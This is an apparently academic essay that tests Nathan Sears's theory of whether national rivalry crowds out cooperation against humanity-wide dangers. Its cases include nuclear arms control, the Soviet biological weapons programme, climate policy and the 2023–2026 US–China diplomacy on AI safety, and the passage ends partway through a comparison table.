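| Officials in one country share the same evidence | Their estimates of the threat are similar | Those seeking votes or funds give the highest estimates | The service that would get the weapon gives the highest estimate | Estimates follow doctrine in every office |
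| A new leader takes over while the rival stays the same | Little changes | Policy changes if the leader has different supporters | Little changes | Policy changes if the leader drops the doctrine |
| The rivalry ends | Arming falls sharply | The coalition looks for another enemy | Old methods and projects survive | Policy changes only if beliefs do |
| A common danger has no rival behind it | Fear of attack does not prevent action | States act unless a powerful group would lose | States act if some agency is responsible for it | States neglect it if they assume they will last forever |

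## Whether national and humanity framings really compete

A government may fear both a rival and a common danger, just as people can worry about burglars and fire at the same time. If so, the national and humanity narratives need not compete as Sears described, with only one able to prevail. A historian could then find the national framing in every failure even though it had not displaced the humanity framing.

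Lewis-Jones takes the contest literally. In his paper on deterrence and humanity's survival, he argues that the securitization of humanity must "overwhelm" that of deterrence before anyone can replace the present nuclear order. Spelled out, the argument for displacement runs as follows:

1. The national framing protects one state, and the humanity framing protects everyone.
2. The national framing locates the danger in a rival, and the humanity framing locates it in the weapon or technology.
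3. The national framing calls for armament and the humanity framing for restraint, and a government cannot do both.
4. Leaders have limited attention, money and political support, so whatever they spend on the rival they withhold from the common danger.
5. A government that adopts the national framing therefore gives up the measures that would have protected humanity.

The conclusion that the two framings compete depends mostly on the claims about measures and attention. A government could protect both the nation and humanity from two different dangers with a single policy if the measures were compatible and it had attention to spare.

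### Whether a state can outlive humanity

No state would survive the end of humanity, so humanity's survival is already part of every national interest. Lewis-Jones writes in his 2025 article on existential security that protection for humanity will come only if states pursue it as their own national interest. *A New Vision of National Security*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument about climate change, from which no country can protect itself alone.

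The overlap is only partial, because a state can perish while humanity survives. Suppose a government that cares only about its own country puts the chance of a war that destroys everyone at 5 per cent. If there is no such war, it puts the chance that a rival conquers the country at 10 per cent. The country's chance of survival is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. A treaty that cuts the first risk to 2 per cent but raises the second to 12 per cent improves this to 86.2 per cent, so the government signs. If the treaty instead raises the second risk to 14 per cent, the country's chance falls to 84.3 per cent and the government refuses. Someone who put humanity first would sign either version, because both cut the risk of a war that destroys everyone by more than half.

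The two framings also differ in time horizon. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president who serves eight years faces a chance of just under 8 per cent, but the chance over a century is 63 per cent. According to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people alive today get most of the benefit of nuclear deterrence, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Each generation could find deterrence attractive until war broke out. National interest therefore gives leaders reason to act together mainly against dangers they expect to face themselves.

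### Rivals who both spoke for humanity

The Cold War does not fit a neat division between treating a rival as the threat and treating a weapon as the threat. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver analyse it as a competition between universal claims. Vuori sets out the four kinds they distinguish. Inclusive universalisms, such as Marxism and Christianity, offer everyone a better way to live, while exclusive ones, such as Nazism, claim superior rights for one group. A third kind defends international institutions such as state sovereignty, and a fourth warns of a physical danger to humanity or the planet. Liberalism and communism are both inclusive, so each camp could see its rival as an obstacle to the good of all mankind and arm against it in mankind's name.

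NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that made the case for American rearmament, said that civilization, as well as the United States, could be destroyed, but the danger it described was Soviet power. American officials wrote it for other officials, so the language about civilization was not just propaganda for foreigners, although Acheson later admitted that the paper's purpose was to bludgeon the top of the government into a decision.

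Buzan and Wæver note that liberal democracies tend to recognize one another as the same kind of state, whereas each communist state regards only itself as truly communist. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits this description. In July 1963 the Soviet party wrote in an open letter to the Chinese that atomic bombs do not distinguish between capitalists and workers. Three weeks later the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban, which China denounced as a fraud on the people of the world. The treaty reduced fallout, but it put pressure on China, which had not yet tested a bomb.

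| Document | What needs protection | Source of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's speech, 1946 | The people of every country | Atomic weapons, and any state that cheats | International control, with the United States giving up its bombs last |
| NSC-68, 1950 | The United States and civilization | The Soviet Union | A rapid military build-up |
| Russell–Einstein manifesto, 1955 | The human species | War with hydrogen bombs | Governments settle their disputes peacefully |
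| Chinese statement on its first nuclear test, 1964 | The Chinese people and world peace | American nuclear threats | A Chinese bomb, and then the abolition of all such weapons |

Only the manifesto fits the humanity framing in every column, and its signatories did not govern any country. The other three are framed on behalf of more than one nation, but they present a rival or a cheat as at least part of the danger. The choice of referent object therefore seems to matter less than what leaders believe the danger is.

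Lewis-Jones tries to keep the two dangers apart by distinguishing physical threats from symbolic ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were violent, but they did not threaten the existence of the American people in the way a large nuclear war would. The distinction is useful for terrorism but works badly for nuclear rivals. Soviet missiles were a physical threat to American cities, and an American who feared the missiles had reason to fear the government that controlled them.

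The humanity framing can also produce enemies. Schmelzle (2020) argues in *Menschheit als Argument* (roughly, "humanity as an argument") that a government has less reason to respect another country's sovereignty if it thinks that country's domestic policies endanger everyone. It might use force to stop its neighbour clearing rainforest or extracting fossil fuels. Or it might start cooling the planet on its own by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and another state might attack to stop it. Schmelzle also considers the more hopeful theory that shared dangers will push states to cooperate, but sees little sign of this in climate policy. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which also endangered every country, many governments hoarded protective equipment and banned its export.

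### Measures and attention

The claim that the measures are incompatible is correct for the central choice, since a government cannot both build a weapon and renounce it, but wrong for many smaller ones. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. By making unauthorized use harder, the locks protected the United States and everyone else, and they did not require him to trust Moscow. Mexico led the negotiations for the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America. Lewis-Jones cites this as a case of a state pursuing existential security, but the treaty also helped keep Mexico out of any nuclear war. Mexico had no nuclear rival and gave up little, so its example is less encouraging for the great powers.

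Defenders of deterrence deny that the two framings compete, because they think armament prevents the catastrophe. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, observes that survival has come to rest on the threat of total annihilation. An appeal to humanity's survival therefore does not settle whether a government should arm or disarm, since people on both sides can make it.

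Climate change presents the opposite difficulty. Countries that burn a lot of fossil fuel create much of the danger they face, so they can frame it in national terms without naming an enemy. But that framing can still favour the wrong measure. A sea wall protects only the country that builds it, while a cut in emissions helps everyone, and a finance minister concerned only with national security might put the wall first.

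Attention and money are limited, but governments sometimes funded tools for the rivalry that common restraint also needed. The United States developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests because it feared a Soviet bomb, and Fermi and Rabi then relied on them when they proposed a pledge without inspectors. Spy satellites were later used to verify limits on missile launchers.

A broad framing can also gain attention when it is tied to local concerns. Vuori describes how an issue that matters to one country can gain global significance, and how universal claims may link national ones without taking priority over them. During the Cold War, for instance, Indonesians could easily fit anti-communism into their existing ideas about dangerous elements in society. The American war on terror did not catch on there in the same way, although its advocates also appealed to local values.

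Leaders may also neglect a shared danger when no other concern has displaced it from their attention. Having a rival may make them neglect something as rare as nuclear war even more, but a government with no enemies could be just as complacent.

### China and the language of humanity

China has combined an appeal to humanity with a national nuclear programme since its first test, on 16 October 1964. Its government said that day that it was building the bomb to break the nuclear powers' monopoly. It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit on abolishing them. The other nuclear powers had not accepted such a restraint, but China gave up little by accepting it, because a country with a handful of bombs had nothing to gain from starting a nuclear war with the United States.

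Vuori examines speeches by Chinese leaders, white papers and other official statements on the Cold War, nuclear weapons, climate change and terrorism. He argues that this language lets China tell a consistent story about itself and its moral values while its position among the major powers changes. Lewis-Jones finds the same need for a stable identity behind deterrence. If Vuori is right, appeals to humanity serve a national purpose even when the speakers are sincere.

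More recently, Xi Jinping has spoken of a "community of a shared future for humankind" and said that no country can solve a global problem alone. China has also proposed a Global Development Initiative and a Global Security Initiative. Vuori asks whether China is starting to make universal security claims after a long period of responding to other countries' claims. In his view, a state that makes such a claim is bidding for a leading position, and the bid can burden that state whether or not others accept it.

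Vuori connects China's growing activity in global governance to its need to protect its interests abroad. Chinese leaders have given the army tasks beyond defending the country's territory, and a 2015 official paper lists terrorism, piracy, natural disasters and epidemics among the threats to overseas interests. China has also set up its first overseas military logistics port, in Djibouti. Piracy and epidemics harm many countries, so these reasons may be sincere, but they also justify a wider military presence.

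China promoted these ideas while rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal. The two framings have evidently coexisted in Chinese policy for sixty years, so a historian who finds one in a speech can't assume the speaker has rejected the other.

### Who speaks for humanity

The Chinese case gives some support to Hobson and Corry, who warn that security for humanity could become the work of a global elite and extend existing hierarchies between states. They point out that people who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded others from it and classed them as savages who belonged to nature. Treating humanity as a single victim can also obscure that some groups face much more danger than others, and that some did much more to cause it.

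Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be distant and consist only of conditions that make some future harm possible. An emergency directed at a threat can end when the threat does, but conditions that might lead to a catastrophe will always exist. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which they think shows how this reasoning can lead to surveilling the whole planet and policing people before they have done anything.

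Schmelzle explains why such powers would be hard to resist. In an ordinary dispute about security, citizens can reply that freedom matters too. German campaigners did this in the 2000s, when they used the slogan "freedom instead of fear" to oppose the storage of everyone's communications data. But humanity's survival is a precondition for freedom and every other value, so almost any sacrifice to protect it can look proportionate. International bodies have already widened their own powers in response to lesser dangers, as the UN Security Council did after the attacks of September 2001 and the World Health Organization did during the SARS outbreak of 2003.

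Lewis-Jones suggests that a supranational body, probably the Security Council, might take control of thermonuclear weapons. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and a veto, so the states that created the danger would be in charge of protecting everyone from it. Lewis-Jones acknowledges that securitizing humanity would have significant drawbacks and risks of its own.

Sears has a partial reply, because his 2020 framework relies on mutual restraint. A government that invokes humanity to disarm others while keeping its own weapons is not practising mutual restraint. Observers can check what the speaker's own country gave up without agreeing on who represents humanity. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe meets this standard better than Baruch's offer to give up American bombs last.

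The reply is weaker when great powers restrain one another but dominate everyone else, as the superpowers arguably did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Restraint between Washington and Moscow could reduce the danger of war and still leave other countries with no say in how much danger remained. Sears himself had doubts about speaking for a single humanity, as his 2020 remark about papering over difference shows. Hobson and Corry go further and ask who gets to define humanity, which mutual restraint alone does not answer.

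### A test for crowding out

It matters for Sears's theory whether the national framing leaves humanity less protected, and the presence of both framings alone cannot show that it does. A more demanding test is whether the national framing ruled out a measure that was under consideration and would have reduced the common danger.

A national framing can crowd out a humanity framing only if a proposal to protect humanity is before people who could adopt it. That was possible in Washington in 1945, where the cabinet discussed Stimson's proposed covenant, but probably not in Moscow, where Stalin was not weighing any such measure.

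A historian then has to estimate what the measure would have achieved, allowing for the rival's response. If one government gives up a weapon and its rival builds it anyway, humanity may be no safer. Finally, the historian should find evidence in the records that officials dropped the measure because they came to see it as a national loss, and would otherwise have kept it. If they dropped it because it was expensive or impossible to verify, the national framing was not the cause.

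The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed comes fairly close to meeting the test. Truman had the proposal in writing, and it was neglected chiefly out of fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, though secrecy and poor staff work contributed. Even if Stalin had gone on to build the bomb, the pledge might have delayed testing or exposed a Soviet refusal, so it is hard to say that humanity lost nothing.

The 1970 proposals to ban multiple warheads are a stronger example on the first two points, because both governments had a ban under discussion and an effective one would have reduced the common danger. But each proposal favoured its sponsor, so the talks could have failed even if neither government had described the other as a threat to its survival. To show that the framing made the difference, a historian would need evidence that officials were willing to accept a less favourable ban until someone persuaded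 them that it endangered the nation.

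## Artificial intelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China

Sears coded the case of artificial intelligence as a failure in early 2023, while governments were still working out what to do about it. That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that the risks called for international cooperation, but they set no limits on the models. Although both great powers had publicly accepted a warning made on behalf of people everywhere, the case would still count as a failure under Sears's definition, which depends on what states do about a danger.

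### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The United States was already treating AI as part of its rivalry with China. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules about two weeks before Bletchley. Two days before the meeting, President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their training and test results to the government. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supply. A national security law therefore supported a rule that might also protect people outside the United States, which fits Vuori's point that national emergencies give governments powers.

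Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The repeal nearly meets the test for crowding out, because the reporting rule was in force and the officials who dropped it spoke of national advantage. But the Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal the order for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", so party politics would explain the repeal even without the rivalry with China. That rivalry had changed little between the two presidents, so it can't by itself explain the reversal.

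The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It acknowledges that nobody understands well how the most advanced models work internally, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to using them in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan also tells research institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. That would make it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon with AI's help, whichever country they meant to attack.

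China published its own plan for governing AI three days later. The plan describes AI as a potential public good for all humanity and gives the United Nations a central role. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. More than a year later, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry still wanted the UN to be the main channel, alongside talks with Washington. China may well be sincere, but UN rules would also give it more say over a technology in which American companies lead.

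On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The commitments were voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force. The accord fits neither of Sears's narratives well, because it has companies manage risks much as banks do and requires no restraint from foreign governments.

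Talks with China moved slowly. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in the spring of 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). The two governments held their first dialogue on AI that September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and a further dialogue was due in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Chinese state media continued to call it AI.

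Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could make models safer in both countries, but they would not limit what either government could build.

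When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Chinese state media account, reports Xi's remark about human control but not this agreement.

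In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His government had tightened its restrictions on chips three days before the summit. The understanding about military decisions was easy to reconcile with these policies because it required neither country to give up a system or slow its research. It would also be very hard to check, since an outsider can seldom tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

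### Counting words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sorted passages from 25 official American texts on AI under thirty codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary". They distinguish a threat logic, based on identifying an enemy and acting urgently, from a risk logic, based on managing possible harms through rules and monitoring. Biden's 2023 executive order mostly follows the risk logic. Regulation accounts for 20.3 per cent of the codes assigned to it, and militarization for 1.6 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounts for 3.3 per cent and militarization for 10.7 per cent, and the report refers to China 696 times.

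The contrast is large, but a national security commission was bound to write about national security. The study suggests that the party in power may also matter, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, but it finds too few of them to settle the question. The results also depend on how the researchers chose the texts and interpreted each passage, and the press articles came only from CNN and *The New York Times*.

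Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give policy examples that are more useful for testing Sears's argument. A government worried about its own safety might require companies to stop their models from helping to make biological weapons, which would protect other countries too. It might also make companies guard their models against Chinese theft, which would keep the models from terrorists as well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on the referent object than on how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose. The rule on synthetic DNA supports this conclusion, since it appears in the same plan as the race for dominance.

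Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare American, Chinese and European policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They move a window of 15 words through each set of texts and record which terms appear in it together. Their measure of association is

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] / −ln *P*(*x*, *y*)

*P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the words appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10 per cent of windows. They would appear together in 1 per cent of windows by chance. If they appear together in 5 per cent, the score is ln 5 / ln 20, or 0.54.

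| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term connected to the most others | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Word most closely associated with safety | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |
| Windows containing that word | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Approximate number of uses | 65 | 1 | 9 |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. Europe uses it for certifying products, the United States for trying to make systems reliable, and China for protecting social order. Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry is a poor explanation for the lack of common rules because the governments are not competing over the same thing.

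The last row of the table, derived from the study's own counts, is a reason for caution. If the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word falls within 15 windows, so "robustness" apparently occurs only once in the American texts. The published scores also imply that the American network is based on only about 2,000 windows, too few to cover the whole of Biden's order, which the study lists among its sources. The European result is based on much more data.

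The conclusion about rivalry would not follow even with better data, because two governments can write different rules for chatbots at home and still compete for the same chips or fear each other's military systems. The study does suggest a cause of failure that Sears's theory leaves out. Negotiators could agree on "safety" and later find they had promised different things. The study acknowledges that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

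### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He expected that AI systems would take over AI research within a few years and that progress would become extremely fast. He argued that the United States had to stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. He doubted that a treaty would hold, because a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

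Gideon Futerman, writing online as Deogin, used Sears's theory to argue that the essay would help to create the race it described. By his count, it mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one unambiguously to the danger that AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is the theft of a crucial model by "China, or another adversary". Futerman thinks that once a government believes its survival depends on supremacy in AI, it will race even without a real competitor, and that slowing down later will be harder than Aschenbrenner assumes.

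The word counts show what the essay emphasizes but don't measure its effects. Five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people at most mental tasks. The timing is consistent with Futerman's charge. Aschenbrenner may have strengthened the national narrative, but he did not start it. The United States had restricted chip sales nearly two years before the essay, and the national security commission had referred to China throughout a report even earlier.

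Stephen Clare objects that incentives rather than narratives make agreements unstable, but his view is partly compatible with Futerman's charge, because narratives can change how leaders see their incentives. As in the example of two countries deciding whether to arm, restraint takes far more trust once leaders see falling behind as a disaster. An essay can change what officials think a rival's breakthrough would do to the United States, even though it can't change the actual effect. Because nobody has seen such a breakthrough, officials have little besides such arguments on which to base their judgment.

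The record since then slightly favours Clare. Biden and Trump described AI very differently but got much the same thing from China. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea to other major military decisions. Neither president obtained a limit on what either country could develop. If leaders' language were decisive, the two presidents' results would probably have differed more, although Biden's actions towards China were always closer to Trump's than his words were.

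### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some people who describe AI as a national security problem do not want a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state would act to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. It would first spy on the project, then perhaps sabotage the model's training through cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should try to build such AI. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice and respond.

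The three authors appeal to each state's fear for its own survival but argue for mutual restraint, which is hard to reconcile with the view that national framings lead to a contest for supremacy. They also want the United States to remain competitive, for instance by making more of its own chips, so the restraint applies only to bids for dominance. Governments might disagree about when ordinary progress becomes such a bid.

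The proposal also resembles a pre-emptive strike on a rival's data centres, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give as an extreme example of the harm that national securitization could do. Sabotage requires a government to act against an unfinished project based on an estimate, whereas assured destruction requires it to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

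Suppose leaders expect a rival's AI project to do them 100 units of harm if it succeeds, and an attack certain to stop it to do them 10, including the harm from any retaliation. Attacking is then the better choice if they think the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If their estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of the projects they attack near that threshold would have failed anyway. If they come to expect 1,000 units of harm from the rival's success, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Greater fear of the rival therefore makes the threat of attack a more credible deterrent, but also makes a needless war more likely.

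### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the premise, shared by Aschenbrenner and many officials, that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence the Chinese government is pursuing this goal, and that China has put more emphasis on using AI throughout its economy. On his account, American companies and their allies have promoted the idea of a race, which helps anyone who opposes regulation. The idea could also come true if China believed it and responded.

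Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view of China in October 2026, writing that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They still consider a race a serious danger, because either country might be overtaken, fear of being overtaken might start a war, and both might lose control of what they built. There is also evidence against their view of China. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. A company's goal is not necessarily its government's, but outsiders would have trouble telling when the government had adopted it.

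Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that the United States and China are locked in a contest for superintelligence. This helps the part of Sears's theory that is hardest to support, although it seems at first to weaken the theory. If China was not racing, American haste can't have been a simple response to what China was doing, and a mistaken national narrative becomes a more likely cause. But companies may also have been in a hurry for reasons unrelated to China.

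### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws requiring outside tests and giving the government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

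These calls count against any simple version of the pattern, in which the leading country in a technology sees a warning only as a reason to go faster. People who stood to gain a great deal from speed publicly asked for restraint during the rivalry. They also had far more influence than the atomic scientists did in 1946, because they ran the laboratories. But Sears's claim concerns governments. Rendall and colleagues cite a report from that September headed "Trump says a smart president is all that's needed to rein in A.I.", and quote Trump insisting that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so.

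Amodei has also long supported strict controls on selling chips to China. He combines the two narratives, since he wants both a lead over China and restraint at the frontier, and thinks the lead would make the restraint feasible. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about safety. Classifying either man under only one narrative would omit what is distinctive about his view.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But companies that sincerely feared the technology and could not slow down alone would probably make the same proposals. A laboratory that waits 90 days may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor in the same city, even if no Chinese laboratory existed. Only a rule that binds all laboratories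 removes that pressure. One source of the common danger from AI is therefore ordinary commercial competition, which a theory about fear between great powers does not explain.

National rivalry and commercial interest often favor the same policies, which makes the two motives hard to separate. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Such policies would benefit Meta whether or not Zuckerberg worried about China, much as the missile gap benefited missile makers.

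Profit and national security can conflict in the chip trade, because Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, profits by selling to China. In November 2026 American rules still allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200, its second tier of AI chip, under licence. A government that regarded AI supremacy as a matter of national survival would be unlikely to sell its rival such advanced chips unless it thought this would keep the rival dependent on American products. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. A Chinese government that feared depending on the United States would have good reason not to buy the chips, whereas one desperate to win a race to superintelligence might have bought all it could get.

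## Whether the pattern holds across cases

If rivalry keeps great powers from dealing with common dangers, they should agree less often when they are rivals. Sears's three detailed studies can't test this, because by the end of each case the United States had a serious rival. A fair comparison also needs cases in which countries with little to fear from one another failed to agree.

In the table, rivalry is high if one great power whose consent mattered regarded another as its main military enemy. Cooperation means that the great powers accepted a measure that at least partly reduced a common danger. Sears's standard is stricter because it requires a sufficient response. The table includes several dangers that could not have ended civilization by themselves, because there are too few cases of dangers that could.

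| | Cooperation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | Partial test ban (1963), Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), smallpox eradication (1967–80) | Control of atomic energy (1946), hydrogen bomb (1949–50), multiple warheads (1970), anti-satellite weapons (1978–89), artificial intelligence (so far) |
| Low rivalry | Ozone layer (1987), Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Nuclear disarmament (1990s), climate policy (1990s), inspections for biological weapons (1993–2001) |

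The great powers cooperated in five of the ten cases under high rivalry and in two of the five under low rivalry. Rivalry therefore does not rule out cooperation. The proportions are much weaker evidence, because adding cases could change them.

### Reasons for the coding

The 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty count as cooperation, although neither reduced the superpowers' own arsenals. They count because the test ban ended most radioactive fallout and the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed most other countries not to build nuclear weapons.

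Cooperation against smallpox was easier still. A Soviet delegate, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the main campaign from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine. But Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet armed forces had turned the smallpox virus into a weapon by the early 1970s, while their government was still helping to eradicate the disease.

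The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is harder to classify. The United States and the Soviet Union were still military rivals when it was adopted in September 1987, though relations were improving quickly. The table puts the protocol under low rivalry because the main dispute was between the United States and Western Europe, allies that made most of the harmful gases. The Soviet Union made far less and signed after winning an exception for factories it had already planned.

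The Chemical Weapons Convention is a clearer case of cooperation under low rivalry. The United States, Russia and China agreed to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors.

In the 1990s the great powers had an unusually good opportunity to give up nuclear weapons. By 2000 the United States and Russia had roughly halved their combined stockpile from its peak, but they still had more than 20,000 warheads between them, and the US Senate had rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The table lists this as a failure to disarm. Someone who thinks halving the arsenals deserves as much credit as a partial test ban would move this case to the other column.

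On climate change, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, bound only rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Senators worried about competition from Chinese and Indian factories, so relative gains played a part, but hardly any saw those factories as a military threat.

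From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated how to check compliance. According to *Preventing Biological Warfare* (2002), most countries would probably have accepted the final text, but the United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Ambassador Mahley, later complained that many Western delegations had used the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Dando and Whitby (2025), who quote him, conclude from his account that conditions inside the American administration also contributed to the failure.

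### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield questions the success of the Biological Weapons Convention because the secret Soviet programme was the largest ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

The timing makes the question even harder for Sears. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972. Zilinskas can only place the decision between 1969 and 1971 because the Soviet documents are still secret. On either dating, Soviet leaders had decided to expand the programme before they promised to give it up, so there was no real consensus for them to abandon later.

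The United States had also given up its offensive programme before the treaty. President Nixon announced the programme's end in November 1969, and the government began destroying its stocks in 1971. The treaty therefore changed neither superpower's plans. It probably made it harder for a later president to restart the American programme, and it may have discouraged other countries. It also gave Moscow a reason to hide its weapons, so Moscow could not use them openly as a deterrent.

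The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were standby plants for a major war, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Leitenberg points out that Soviet aircraft could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska, and infers that the targets were in Europe and China. Zilinskas thinks the generals may also have wanted contagious germs to infect Americans who survived a nuclear war. Smallpox released for that purpose would almost certainly have spread to other countries. By Sears's own standard, it is hard to call the treaty's first twenty years a success.

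### The missing missile defence treaty

Belfield also asks why Sears left out the limits on missile defences, which Belfield considers an excellent example of great powers reaching consensus. The 1972 treaty allowed each superpower two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site.

Soviet leaders changed their minds about limiting missile defences. When American leaders proposed limits at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral. Emanuel Adler, whose work Belfield cites, argues that experts developed the case for limits in the United States and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that American engineers would build a better defence than theirs.

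Sears may have left out the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he was listing attempts to present something as a threat to humanity, and officials defended the treaty's limits mainly as a way to preserve each country's ability to retaliate. But that criterion excludes agreements that rivals reached for national security reasons alone, which are among the cases most likely to count against him. The treaty also lasted through the worst tension of the early 1980s, and the United States withdrew in 2002, when its relations with Russia were fairly good.

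The next table shows how the comparison changes under different answers to Belfield's two questions and other reasonable choices. Each row makes only the described change to the first table.

| Coding | Cooperation under high rivalry | Cooperation under low rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 5 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
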